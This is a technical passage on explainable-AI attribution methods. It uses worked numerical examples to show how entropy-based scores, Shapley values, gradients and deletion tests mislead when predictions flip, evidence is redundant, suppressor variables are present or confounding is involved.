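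The Shapley value of a lone input is the total change, so an entropy-based score is again zero. A second input can change this. Suppose a model starts at 50/50, input A multiplies the odds of "yes" by 9, and input B divides them by 81. A alone leads to 90/10, and both together lead to 10/90. B reduces entropy by zero if it comes after A, but by 0.905 bits if it comes first, so its Shapley value is 0.45 bits. A receives a positive score, 0.08 bits, even though it made the final answer, "no", less likely. Shapley values for the probability of "no" show these opposing effects, with −0.24 for A and +0.64 for B.

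### Relevant evidence that raises doubt

Evidence against a confident prediction usually raises entropy before it lowers it. *Generalized Information Theory Meets Human Cognition* (Crupi, Nelson and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a move from 90/10 to 60/40, which raises entropy by 0.50 bits. A move to 50/50 raises it by 0.53 bits, the largest possible increase from 90/10. If such a shift is enough to stop a doctor from operating, the evidence decided the doctor's choice, yet a ranking by entropy reduction places it below evidence that had no effect.

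*Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus* shows how this can happen when one condition is less predictable than the rest. A rat runs along a track with six positions, and a nerve cell called a place cell fires in only one of them. The firing rate there varies around 20 spikes per second, while elsewhere it is always zero. Knowing that the rat is in that position reveals that the cell is firing, but not exactly how fast. Entropy reduction therefore ranks the position as the least informative of the six, while KL divergence ranks it as the most informative.

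In a simplified version, the firing rate in the preferred position takes one of eight values with equal probability. Learning that the rat is there raises the entropy of the firing rate by 1.85 bits, while learning that it is in any other position lowers the entropy by 1.15 bits. The corresponding KL divergences are 2.58 and 0.26 bits. The entropy reduction and the KL divergence both average 0.65 bits over the six positions.

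Psychologists have argued over whether to measure the value of evidence by how much it reduces uncertainty. Oaksford and Chater (1994) proposed that people choosing which cards to turn over to test a rule pick those with the greatest expected reduction in entropy. Evans and Over (1996), in *Rationality in the Selection Task*, objected that this was psychologically implausible and inadequate as a standard for the value of knowledge to an individual. The second objection also matters for attribution. Someone about to bet heavily on a belief held with 90 percent confidence benefits from learning that the odds are really even, although this makes them less certain.

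Using the absolute value of the entropy change is a simple partial remedy. In the table of four inputs, it would move the input that led to 50/50 from last place to first, but the input that caused the flip would still score zero. The KL divergence, the JSD and the probability of "yes" all detect both effects. Min-entropy rises by 0.848 bits for the 50/50 input, more than ordinary entropy does, but an analyst who looked only for reductions would still rank that input last.

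The gradient of entropy can miss an input's effect in a different way. Suppose that as an input increases from 0 to 1, the log-odds of "yes" fall linearly from those of a 90/10 prediction to zero. When the input reaches 1, the prediction is 50/50 and the gradient of entropy is zero because entropy is at its peak. Yet the probability of "yes" is falling fastest at that point, by 0.55 per unit of input. Integrated Gradients avoids the problem by adding up the gradients between 0 and 1, which assigns the input the full entropy increase of 0.531 bits.

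Shapley averaging can completely hide conflicting evidence. Suppose a model starts at 50/50, A multiplies the odds of "yes" by 9, and B divides them by 9, so the model ends at 50/50. Whichever input comes first lowers entropy and the other raises it by the same amount, so both have a Shapley value of zero in the information-gain game. Both also get zero in the KL game of Watson and colleagues, because each input moves the prediction 0.737 bits away from its final value in one order and 0.737 bits back in the other. Shapley values for the probability of "yes" are +0.4 for A and −0.4 for B, which correctly show that the inputs have strong, opposite effects. Removing either input alone would also reveal its effect, because the prediction would move to 10/90 without A or 90/10 without B.

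### Ruling out unlikely answers

With three or more possible answers, an input can reduce entropy by making unlikely answers even less likely, without helping to choose between the leading ones. *Stochastic Encodings for Active Feature Acquisition* (Norcliffe, Lee and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to a common method for deciding what to measure next, such as which medical test to order. The method picks the input with the largest expected entropy reduction. It can also overlook an input that is useful only for showing which other input to consult, but the problem with unlikely answers arises even when choosing a single input.

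A model that assigns equal probabilities to three classes has a predictive entropy of 1.099 nats. If one input changes the prediction to [0.5, 0.5, 0], entropy falls by 0.405 nats, to 0.693. If another input instead changes it to [0.7, 0.15, 0.15], entropy falls by only 0.280 nats, to 0.819. Yet only the second prediction has a single most likely class, and a person who guessed from it would be right 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the first.

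Replacing entropy with a divergence leaves the two predictions in the same order. The KL divergence from a uniform distribution always equals the drop in entropy, so it gives the same scores, 0.405 and 0.280 nats. JSD gives 0.132 and 0.069 nats. However, [0.7, 0.15, 0.15] is the more certain prediction when measured by the probability of the best guess or by min-entropy, which is 0.357 nats compared with 0.693 for the other prediction.

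Crupi and colleagues use a similar pair to show that which prediction is more uncertain can depend on the measure of uncertainty. Three viruses could have caused an infection, and the probabilities are either [0.49, 0.49, 0.02] or [0.70, 0.15, 0.15]. Shannon entropy is higher for [0.70, 0.15, 0.15]. Quadratic entropy, 1 − Σ p(y)², is higher for [0.49, 0.49, 0.02], as is the probability that the best guess is wrong. Hartley entropy, the logarithm of the number of outcomes with nonzero probability, is the same for both. It falls only when evidence eliminates an outcome completely, so reducing a virus's probability from 15 percent to 2 percent doesn't change it.

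Norcliffe and colleagues also constructed a case in which the average entropy reduction selects the less useful of two features. Each feature takes the value 1, 2 or 3 at random. Three classes each start with a score of zero. Feature 1 determines which class loses 8 points, and feature 2 determines which class gains 6.5. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to one.

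| Feature known | Probabilities, largest first | Entropy (nats) | Entropy reduction (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.099 | 0 |
| Feature 1 | 0.483, 0.483, 0.033 | 0.817 | 0.2821 |
| Feature 2 | 0.699, 0.150, 0.150 | 0.820 | 0.2785 |

By symmetry, these entropies are the same whichever value the feature takes, so averaging cannot change their order. A method that maximises mutual information therefore chooses feature 1. The margin is less than 0.004 nats, and slightly different point values would reverse it, but the best guess is right only 48 percent of the time with feature 1, compared with 70 percent with feature 2.

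Shapley values based on entropy still rank the two features incorrectly. Averaged over all nine combinations of values, feature 1 scores 0.389 nats and feature 2 scores 0.385. With only two inputs, the gap between their Shapley values always equals the gap between their effects when each is used alone, so averaging over the order in which they are added cannot reverse the ranking. The error comes from using entropy as the payoff, not from the Shapley calculation. If the payoff is instead the probability that the best guess is right, feature 1 scores 13 percentage points and feature 2 scores 35.

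The gradient of the leading class's probability is also larger for feature 2. Suppose class 1 loses 8 points and class 2 gains 6.5, which gives class 2 a probability of 99.85 percent. That probability is about 3,000 times as sensitive to the gain as to the loss. But both gradients are very small because the probability is close to 1. A reader who compared them with gradients from less certain predictions might dismiss both features.

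The problem worsens as the number of possible answers grows. *Multi-Class Active Learning for Image Classification* (Joshi, Porikli and Papanikolopoulos, 2009) compares two predictions over ten classes. One has an entropy of 1.34 but splits most of its probability almost evenly between two classes. The other has a clear favourite but an entropy of 1.69, because it gives small probabilities to classes that are almost certainly wrong. A language model has far more possible outcomes. If it gives one token 90 percent probability and spreads the rest evenly over 1,000 others, the entropy is 1.47 bits, higher than the 1 bit of an even split between two tokens.

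Joshi and colleagues replace entropy with the gap between the two highest probabilities to choose which images a person should label for training. A small gap marks the cases where the classifier is most uncertain. The gap is 0 for [0.5, 0.5, 0] and 0.55 for [0.7, 0.15, 0.15]. As an attribution score, it would still miss a change in the predicted class from 90/10 to 10/90, since the gap is 0.8 in both cases.

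Norcliffe and colleagues suggest min-entropy as a better target for identifying the single most likely class, but they point out that it lacks the theoretical support of Shannon entropy. Minimising Shannon entropy is equivalent to maximising a KL divergence, but this equivalence doesn't hold for min-entropy and its corresponding divergence. Min-entropy also fails the concavity condition that Crupi and colleagues give for the average reduction in entropy to never be negative.

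In the example of the friend with two coins, heads has a probability of 0.745 before the friend speaks, and the min-entropy is 0.425 bits. Afterwards it is 1 bit for the fair coin and 0.014 bits for the biased one, an average of 0.507. The friend's announcement is relevant, yet it raises min-entropy by 0.083 bits on average. Crupi and colleagues observe that a person who valued information by such a measure should be willing to pay not to hear it. The probability of a wrong guess is concave, so it cannot rise on average, but here it stays at an average of 0.255 because the announcement never changes the best guess. By this measure, the announcement has no effect.

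Norcliffe and colleagues' own method uses gradients. It calculates how strongly each class's probability depends on an internal encoding of each input, then weights the result by the class's current probability, so that nearly impossible classes count for little. They report that the method consistently outperformed the alternatives on synthetic and real datasets, and that the weighting contributed to this. They are more critical of gradients taken with respect to the raw inputs. If zero stands for a missing value, taking the measurement changes the input from zero to the measured value in one step, and the gradient at zero is a poor guide to the effect of such a change.

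Whether an input should get credit for ruling out an answer depends on what the attribution is meant to measure. An input that excludes a fatal disease changes the prediction in an important way, even if two milder diseases remain equally likely. Entropy reduction is a reasonable measure of how far an input narrowed the possibilities, but a poor measure of how much it helped the model choose the answer it gave.

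### Two copies of the same evidence

Removing a redundant input may not change the model's output, because other inputs supply the same information. When the output doesn't change, as in the earlier example of two inputs that carry the same fact, no measure of the change can detect an effect.

Suppose a document states a fact twice. A model predicts 90/10 if both copies are present and 50/50 if both are missing. Let a and b equal 1 when copies A and B are present and 0 when they are absent. At least three models fit this description:

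- The "either" model needs only one copy: p = 0.5 + 0.4(a + b − ab).
- The "A only" model ignores copy B: p = 0.5 + 0.4a.
- The "sum" model adds the two copies: p = 0.5 + 0.2(a + b).

Deleting the copies separately and together gives these increases in entropy, in bits. The Shapley values use the same deletions.

| Model | Delete A | Delete B | Delete both | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
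|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 0 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.266 | 0.266 |
| A only | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.412 | 0.412 | 0.531 | 0.266 | 0.266 |

In the "either" model, deleting one copy leaves the entropy, the min-entropy and the probability of the answer unchanged, and every divergence between the original and new outputs is zero. The plain gradient is also zero, since the slope with respect to a is 0.4(1 − b) and b equals 1. These zeros correctly describe the effect of each copy while the other is present, but they do not mean that the fact itself had no effect.

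The theorem of Watson and colleagues implies that an exact copy has a payoff of zero once the other copy is known. Slightly changing the strength of the evidence will not remove this zero because, unlike the zero from a flipped answer, it does not depend on a coincidence between the probabilities.

Deleting inputs one at a time can also exaggerate their combined effect. In the "sum" model, the effects of deleting each copy separately add up to 0.825 bits, but deleting both together raises entropy by only 0.531 bits. Entropy changes faster near a 90/10 split than near 50/50, so the first deletion has a larger effect than the second. Testing each copy separately counts the larger effect twice.

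Splitting the credit with Shapley values prevents both copies from scoring zero, but it gives the "either" and "sum" models identical scores, although deleting one copy affects only the "sum" model. Integrated Gradients has the same limitation. From a baseline with both copies absent, it assigns 0.2 of the change in probability to each copy in both models.

The removal method can erase the remaining difference between the models. With conditional sampling, an analyst who hides A fills it in from B, and since B is an exact copy, the input doesn't change. Hiding either copy therefore has no effect in any of the three models, and each copy receives half the total Shapley credit, even in the model that never reads B. Deleting text or using a fixed baseline preserves the difference but risks giving the models unfamiliar inputs.

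Splitting credit also distorts rankings when there are many copies. If ten passages in a language model's prompt state the same fact, and any one of them is enough, each has a Shapley value of 0.053 bits. Another passage scoring 0.1 bits would rank above all ten, although together they contribute more than five times as much. An analyst can avoid this by scoring the ten passages as a group, but only after recognising that they state the same fact. Testing every pair among 40 passages takes 780 deletions and still misses a fact that appears three times.

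Removing a piece of evidence can have a small effect on entropy even when no other piece duplicates it. Suppose several independent witnesses each multiply the odds of "yes" by 9, starting from 50/50. The first lowers entropy by 0.531 bits, the second by 0.374 and the third by 0.080. If all three have testified, removing any one of them raises entropy by only 0.080 bits, although each would be persuasive alone. On a log-odds scale, each witness adds log₂ 9, or 3.17, regardless of the order. Log-odds therefore distinguish independent testimony from repetition in this example, because removing an exact copy would leave them unchanged.

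## Inputs that matter only because they resolve ambiguity

An input may carry no information about the outcome alone and become informative only alongside another input. This is the opposite of redundancy, where two copies of the same evidence lose credit because each makes the other unnecessary. The best-studied example of an input that helps only in combination is the suppressor variable, which improves a prediction by cancelling noise in another input. The idea goes back to a 1941 study on predicting success in jobs, school and marriage. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, note that later definitions partly contradict one another.

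### A reading that contains only noise

Suppose the outcome y and a noise term n are independent fair coin flips, each coded as +1 or −1. A model receives two inputs, x₁ = y + n and x₂ = n. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same construction with an arbitrary signal in place of y.

If x₁ is 2, both coins must be +1, and if it is −2, both must be −1, so y is certain. If x₁ is 0, the coins disagree and y is still 50/50. In that case x₂ determines y, because y must be its opposite. But x₂ alone provides no information about y. The table gives the entropy reductions in bits.

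| Value of x₁ | Share of cases | x₁ first | x₂ after x₁ | x₂ first | x₁ after x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or −2 | 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Both orders save the full bit, but they divide it differently. The Shapley value averages the two orders, which gives x₁ 0.75 bits and x₂ 0.25 bits on average across all cases. No single prediction has these scores. x₁ gets the whole bit when it is 2 or −2, and each input gets half a bit when x₁ is 0.

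The linear model x₁ − x₂ recovers y exactly. An analyst who tried several attribution methods on it would get conflicting answers about x₂:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | What a user would conclude about x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights or plain gradient | 1 | −1 | It matters as much as x₁ |
| Integrated Gradients from zero, if x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1 | 0 | 1 | It is the only input that matters |
| Integrated Gradients from zero, if x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 | 2 | −1 | It counts against the correct answer |
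| Accuracy lost when the input's values are shuffled | 50 points | 25 points | It matters half as much as x₁ |
| Average entropy reduction, input revealed first | 0.5 bits | 0 | It is irrelevant |
| Average entropy reduction, input revealed last | 1 bit | 0.5 bits | It matters half as much as x₁ |
| Average Shapley value for information gain | 0.75 bits | 0.25 bits | It matters a third as much as x₁ |
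| Uncertainty attribution | 0 | 0 | Neither input matters |
| Covariance with the model's output | 1 | 0 | It is irrelevant |

Uncertainty attribution assigns zero to both inputs, as it does whenever the inputs fully determine the outcome. The methods in the other rows differ mainly in their assumptions about x₁ when assessing x₂. Any method that changes x₂ while holding x₁ fixed detects an effect, but methods that evaluate x₂ alone do not.

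The entropy scores in the table use the exact probabilities of y given the visible inputs. A careless method of removing inputs can reverse their order. Suppose a classifier is almost certain of y whenever x₁ − x₂ is nonzero, and assigns 50/50 odds when it is zero. If an analyst hides an input by setting it to zero, the average Shapley values become 0.25 bits for x₁ and 0.75 bits for x₂. This happens because 0 is an ordinary value of x₁, meaning that the coins disagree. Hiding x₁ therefore leaves the classifier confident that y is the opposite of x₂, which is wrong half the time. If the analyst instead replaces each hidden input with values sampled independently of the other input, and averages the predictions before taking the entropy, the values are 0.66 bits for x₁ and 0.34 bits for x₂. This restores the correct order, but x₂ now appears to save 0.19 bits even when it is revealed first.

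Martin and Haufe give a medical version of the problem. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient ate breakfast despite being told not to. In their simulated population, 15 percent of patients have diabetes. Glucose averages 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, with random variation. Breakfast is unrelated to diabetes in this simulation, so a doctor who knows only what the patient ate should still estimate a 15 percent chance of diabetes.

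Now suppose the glucose reading is 130. Under these assumptions, the probability of diabetes is 18 percent if the doctor knows nothing about breakfast. It rises to 87 percent if the patient ate 40 grams of carbohydrate, which is too little to explain the reading, and falls to 1 percent if the patient ate 80 grams. Entropy falls by 0.11 bits in the first case and 0.59 in the second, so the breakfast report receives positive credit in both, even though it supports opposite diagnoses. Shapley values for the predicted probability do show direction, but the direction can be misread. Martin and Haufe found that large breakfasts received negative Shapley values, which a reader could take to mean that eating more carbohydrate protects against diabetes.

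### A word that settles the sense of "bank"

Ordinary sentences contain the same pattern. When the last word of "The boat stopped at the bank" is translated into French, "bank" becomes "rive" if it means a riverside and "banque" if it means a financial institution. For simplicity, suppose that the vehicle is equally likely to be a boat or a taxi, and that "bank" always means the riverside after "boat" and the institution after "taxi". Suppose also that the place could be any of 100 equally likely nouns, of which only "bank" is ambiguous.

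If "bank" is visible, revealing "boat" lowers the entropy of the French word by 1 bit. If the place is hidden, revealing "boat" lowers it by only 0.01 bits, because there is only a 1 in 100 chance that the hidden word is ambiguous. The Shapley value of "boat" is about half a bit, which is far from either figure.

A language model reads from left to right, so any method that tracks entropy word by word gives scores that depend on word order. In "The boat stopped at the bank", "boat" comes first and gets 0.01 bits, while "bank" gets 6.64. In "She got to the bank by boat", "boat" resolves the same ambiguity but comes last and gets 1 bit. A low score for an early word is therefore poor evidence that the model ignored it. Deleting "boat" from either full sentence restores the ambiguity, which gives the word a score of 1 bit in both cases. Deletion from the full text is the better test for inputs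 that work only in combination, but the worse one for duplicated evidence.

### A feature that points to another feature

Order effects cause problems when someone must decide what to measure next. Norcliffe and colleagues constructed a case in which the greedy strategy, measuring whichever feature has the largest expected entropy reduction, always leads to a poor first choice.

The indicator problem has d yes/no features, each an independent fair coin flip, and one more feature, the indicator, which is a whole number from 1 to d. The label is the value of the feature the indicator points to. The quickest strategy takes two measurements, first of the indicator and then of the feature it points to.

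A greedy method never begins with the indicator. Knowing that the label is stored in feature 7 leaves the label at 50/50, so the expected entropy reduction is zero. Each yes/no feature saves a little, because it has a 1/d chance of being the label. If such a feature turns out to be 0, the probability that the label is 0 becomes

1/d + ½(d − 1)/d = (d + 1)/(2d).

With three yes/no features, this probability is two thirds and the saving is 0.08 bits, but with ten features they fall to 55 percent and 0.007 bits. Even the smaller saving is greater than zero, so the greedy method picks one of these features at random to measure.

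After that, the indicator becomes valuable. With three features, its expected saving is now 0.25 bits, compared with 0.09 for another yes/no feature. The method reads it second, and finishes at once if the first feature was the right one, which has probability 1/d. Otherwise it needs a third measurement. The average is

2 · (1/d) + 3 · (d − 1)/d = 3 − 1/d,

or 2.9 measurements with ten features.

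Norcliffe and colleagues prove two propositions about this problem. Proposition 4.1 states that no score computed only from the joint distribution of one feature and the label will select the indicator first. This is because the indicator and the label are independent when nothing else has been measured, so such a score cannot distinguish the indicator from an unrelated coin toss. Replacing entropy with KL divergence, JSD or min-entropy would not help, because the score would still average over the unmeasured features before assessing the indicator.

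Proposition 4.2 shows that reversing the two steps fixes the problem. The reversed method calculates how much a feature reduces the label's entropy given particular values of all the other unmeasured features, then averages over those values. The score is therefore the average reduction when the feature is measured last. A yes/no feature measured last matters only if the indicator points to it, so it scores 1/d bits. The indicator matters whenever the yes/no features disagree. With three yes/no features, it scores 0.69 bits, compared with 0.33 for each of the others, and its score approaches 1 bit as d grows. The proof needs at least three yes/no features because with two, all the scores tie at half a bit.

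Shapley values for information gain also rank the indicator highest. With three yes/no features, the indicator receives 0.36 bits on average and each feature receives 0.21. The Shapley average includes orderings in which the indicator is added after other features and so provides information, and these outweigh the zero it receives when it is added first. The drawback is the amount of computation. Norcliffe and colleagues describe the score in Proposition 4.2 as intractable and don't use it in their own method, and a full Shapley calculation requires even more combinations.

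For a single finished prediction, deletion can still miss the indicator. If the three yes/no features are 0, 0 and 1 and the indicator points to the first, hiding the indicator raises the entropy from zero to 0.92 bits. If all three are 0, hiding it changes nothing, because every feature it could point to gives the same answer. Zero change is the correct result for that prediction but would be misleading as a description of how the model works.

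How much the greedy strategy loses in practice depends on the task. Norcliffe and colleagues built three synthetic tasks with eleven features each. The sign of the eleventh feature determines which of two formulas sets the odds of the label. They counted how many features each method measured before it had all the relevant ones. Their own method averages over many possible values of the unmeasured features. DIME trains a network to predict the expected entropy reduction, while EDDI estimates it from a generative model of the data.

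| Task | Minimum possible average | Norcliffe and colleagues' method | DIME | EDDI | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.02 | 4.08 | 9.20 | 9.48 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.10 | 4.58 | 9.21 | 9.50 |
| 3 | 5 | 5.08 | 5.67 | 9.79 | 9.99 |

On the third task, DIME started with feature 7, which is the most informative about the label on its own, while the new method consistently started with feature 11. Yet DIME never needed more than 15 percent above the minimum. EDDI follows the same greedy principle but did little better than choosing at random, mostly because it estimates the entropy poorly. In these tasks, poor estimates hurt performance far more than short-sighted selection did.

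### Cancelling noise and combining information

The noise reading and the indicator both score zero alone. The noise reading helps because it is correlated with the other input, while the indicator is independent of the yes/no features and helps because the label depends on a combination of inputs. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) separates these two effects for explained variance, the share of the outcome's variance that a set of inputs can predict.

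The cooperative impact of two groups of inputs is what they explain together minus the sum of what each explains alone. In the noisy-coin example, x₁ explains half the variance of y, x₂ explains none, and together they explain all of it, so the cooperative impact is one half. It can be split into two parts by finding the best model that adds a function of one group to a function of the other. Whatever that model misses is due to interaction, and the rest of the cooperative impact is due to dependence between the groups. Since x₁ − x₂ is already a sum of this kind, the interaction part is zero and the whole half comes from dependence. If y is the product of two independent ±1 coins, as in the earlier variance example, the cooperative impact is 1 and all of it comes from interaction.

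In one real example, a model predicts house prices from longitude, latitude and distance to the ocean. Longitude and latitude are each of limited use alone, but together they give a location and are highly predictive. Distance to the ocean is useful alone, but longitude and latitude together can replace it. A score based on how much worse the prediction becomes without each input would not distinguish these two cases.

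Even knowing how much variance every subset of inputs explains is not enough to separate the effects of interaction and correlation. König and colleagues construct two systems in which each of two inputs explains half the variance and both together explain all of it. In one system, the inputs are independent and their effects add up. In the other, an interaction adds exactly as much explained variance as a correlation takes away. Shapley values computed from explained variance are therefore the same in both.

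When log loss replaces squared error, the cooperative impact becomes interaction information, which is the entropy reduction from both inputs together minus the reductions from each input alone. It is 0.5 bits for the noisy coins and 1 bit for the product of coins. König and colleagues prove a unique decomposition for variance, so their result does not establish how much of a given entropy reduction comes from interaction.

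### Which attribution methods give credit to suppressors

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived the scores that common attribution methods give to a suppressor. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) Their setting resembles the coin example but has normally distributed noise. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input is the label plus noise, and the second is only noise. The two noise terms have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c.

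The best classifier here is linear. If w₁ is its weight on the first input, its weight on the suppressor is

w₂ = −w₁ · c s₁/s₂.

With a correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the two weights are almost equal in size. If the first input is much noisier than the second, the suppressor's weight can be more than twice the first input's, so keeping only the highest-scoring inputs does not reliably exclude the suppressor.

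Most of the methods gave the suppressor a nonzero score whenever the noise terms were correlated. These included:

- gradients and Integrated Gradients;
- LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs around one input;
- shuffling an input, or setting its weight to zero, and measuring the added error;
- partial dependence plots, which show the average output as one input varies and the others keep their usual distribution;
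- counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change that would reverse the decision;
- Shapley values for the model's output, with either marginal or conditional sampling.

The amount of credit varied. With the values above, shuffling gives the suppressor a score of 0.51 and the informative input a score of 1.91.

A few methods gave the suppressor exactly zero. One, called Pattern, computes the covariance of each input with the model's output. M-plots and FIRM use the average output among cases that share a value of one input, with the remaining inputs varying as they do in the data. All three examine inputs one at a time, which is equivalent to revealing the suppressor first. Shapley values based on explained variance also gave zero when the analysis used one fixed model, but not when it trained a separate model for each subset of inputs.

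Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend marginal sampling for almost all purposes, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional sampling for risk management because marginal sampling tests models on inputs that never occur. Settling this older disagreement would not decide how to treat suppressors, because they receive credit under both rules.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) tested the methods on simulated images of 8 by 8 pixels. A class-dependent signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor of random strength, unrelated to the class, appeared in the upper left and upper right. The upper right corner therefore contained no information about the class, but a classifier could use it to subtract the distractor from the upper left. Correlated noise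 covered the whole image.

The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. The classifiers were almost perfectly accurate at the highest strength. The researchers counted a pixel as truly important only if it contained the signal, and measured how well each method's scores separated those pixels from the rest. On their main measure, 0.5 means chance-level separation and 1 means perfect separation.

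Pattern, FIRM and two neural-network versions of Pattern came close to perfect separation at the highest signal strength. LIME and the shuffling methods levelled off at about 0.6. Shapley values and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards through the network, did moderately well. Shuffling and relevance propagation gave the upper right corner, which contained no signal, more importance than the lower left, which contained signal without the distractor.

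These results show which methods detect an association with the class, but they are not a fair test of which methods detect reliance, because the scoring counted every suppressor pixel as a mistake, even those the classifier needed. The best-performing methods also produced maps for single images that closely matched their maps for the whole dataset and barely resembled the image in question, which is a weakness when explaining individual predictions.

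Neither project tested an entropy score. In the coin example, the suppressor scored zero when it was revealed first and 0.25 bits with Shapley averaging.

### Whether a suppressor should count as important

The dispute is over what "important" should mean. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that a method should highlight an input only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. They call this the statistical association property and consider it necessary for most uses of attributions, including checking models, scientific discovery and choosing interventions.

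Their main concern is that people will misread the attributions. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and blood pressure normally rises with age. A good model will use age to adjust the blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees age highlighted may conclude that older people are more prone to the disease. Wilming and colleagues describe the opposite error in their image benchmark paper, where a doctor who knows that the highlighted variable has nothing to do with the disease may reject a model that is working correctly.

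Attempts to correct a model can go wrong in the same way. *Feature salience* (2026) considers an image classifier that appears to use a watermark. If the watermark is associated with the class, the classifier may have learned a shortcut that will fail elsewhere. But if it only obscures part of the picture, the classifier may be subtracting it, and forcing the classifier to stop could reduce its accuracy for no benefit. Haufe and colleagues apply the argument to hiring. The weight a model puts on a protected attribute such as sex is not enough to tell whether the model is exploiting that attribute or removing its influence from another input.

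The reply is that the model uses the suppressor, so a report of what the model relies on should include it. Chen and colleagues hold more generally that most applications of explainable AI aim to explain the model itself, and that attributions should then reflect the inputs the model uses. In the coin example, if the instrument that records the suppressor, x₂, breaks and returns random values, the model's accuracy falls from 100 to 75 percent. An engineer who had removed x₂ from the list of important inputs would not know to check the instrument.

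Wilming and colleagues object that inputs such as x₁ and x₂ are correlated and cannot vary independently, so changing one alone creates unrealistic cases. This is often true, but in the coin example the argument for reliance needs only real cases. When x₁ is 0, x₂ can be either +1 or −1. These two cases differ only in x₂, and the model correctly gives them opposite answers. Haufe and colleagues cite the sensitivity rule from the original work on Integrated Gradients, which requires a nonzero score for a feature if an input and its baseline differ only in that feature and produce different predictions. If one of these two cases is the baseline for the other, sensitivity requires a nonzero score for x₂ and the association property requires zero, so no attribution method can satisfy both.

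Haufe and colleagues question whether a model "uses" a suppressor. In one of their examples, the first input is X₁ = Y − X₂ and the model adds X₁ and X₂, so its output always equals Y and is independent of X₂. If something in the world changed X₂, X₁ would change by the opposite amount, and the two changes would cancel in the output. But if X₂ alone changed, the output would change with it, so the model does rely on X₂. Similarly, a diagnosis adjusted for age is insensitive to age only because the model takes age into account.

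The two camps agree more on practical use than on definitions. Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing which inputs influence a model can help with debugging, but consider this insufficient without knowledge of the training data. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want a list of every input the model uses, for example to remove the rest, and say that no single explanation can serve developers, doctors and regulators at once.

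Martin and Haufe propose a compromise, cc-Shapley, which moves the credit from the input that resolves the ambiguity to the input it clarifies. When scoring one input, the method treats the others as if someone had set their values instead of observing them. A glucose level that someone has set carries no information about diabetes, so knowing about breakfast can't help interpret it, and breakfast scores zero. Knowing about breakfast still makes an observed glucose level more informative, and the method credits that improvement to glucose. In the coin example, applying the same rule to entropy gives x₁ 0.75 bits and x₂ zero. The scores no longer add up to the full bit, and a user would not learn from them that the model needs x₂.

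Martin and Haufe also simulated a population in which a high body mass index was associated with diabetes. Once the model also had two blood-sugar measurements, a high index received a negative score from ordinary Shapley values but a positive one from cc-Shapley. cc-Shapley requires a causal diagram, which is usually unavailable. On real protein measurements with a known diagram, they judged the method partly by how closely it agreed with scores that consider one input at a time, though they regard those scores as incomplete.

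They regard those scores as incomplete because an outcome can depend on a combination of inputs, none of which is informative alone. Their example is the product of two coin flips. It works if the coins are coded as +1 and −1, but not with the 1 and 0 that they print, because a single 0 already reveals the product. With +1 and −1, the association property rules out both coins, although together they determine the outcome. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge in their benchmark paper that image classes may differ only in how pixels depend on one another. The association property is a sound requirement for claiming that an input alone predicts the outcome, but it is too strict for deciding whether an input is important at all.

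For entropy scores, reporting two numbers for each input avoids much of the dispute. One is the average reduction when the input comes first, and the other is the average reduction when it comes last. If the first is zero and the second is positive, the input is informative only in context, but these numbers are not enough to determine why. For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent ±1 coins that together cause y, which equals their product. In a second system, y and x₂ are the independent coins, and x₂ distorts a measurement of y, so that x₁ = y · x₂. Both systems produce the same four combinations of values with the same probabilities, so every entropy and every Shapley value computed from those probabilities is identical. But flipping the sign of x₂ would change y only in the first system.

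## Causal models: observing an input versus setting it

Two systems can produce the same data and still respond differently when someone changes an input, so entropies computed from observations alone cannot predict the response. Predicting the response requires a causal model, which gives a rule for how each quantity arises from its direct causes. Setting X to x, written do(X = x), replaces X's rule with the constant x and leaves every other rule unchanged. Observing x only selects the cases in which X happened to equal x, and those cases may differ from the rest in other ways.

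### The ice-cream shop

Simoes and colleagues illustrate the difference with an ice-cream shop. Half of all days are warm and half are cold. The owner advertises on a quarter of days, whatever the weather. Sales are 0 (low), 1 (medium) or 2 (high), and warm weather and advertising each add 1. Few people wear shorts on a cold day and some do on a warm day, with a 1 in 64 chance that the number wearing shorts is one step higher.

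Sales are low on three eighths of days, medium on half and high on one eighth, which gives an entropy of 1.41 bits. The table shows the average reduction in this entropy, in bits.

| Quantity | Observing it | Setting it |
|---|---|---|
| People wearing shorts | 0.55 | 0 |
| Advertising | 0.41 | 0.41 |

(The paper prints 0.56 for shorts because it subtracts rounded entropies.)

An owner who acted on the larger entropy reduction would hand out shorts, but this would not change the probabilities for sales. Seeing few people in shorts improves the forecast because it means the day is cold and sales will be low with 75 percent probability. The weather is a confounder, a common cause that makes two quantities vary together although neither affects the other. Advertising shares no cause with sales, so observing it and setting it change the sales forecast in the same way.

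A forecasting model trained on this shop's records would rely heavily on the number of people in shorts. If the model already includes whether the owner advertised, that number removes another 0.94 bits, nearly all the remaining uncertainty. Like the umbrella count in the rain forecast, it would affect the model's forecast without affecting the outcome.

### Causal entropy and causal information gain

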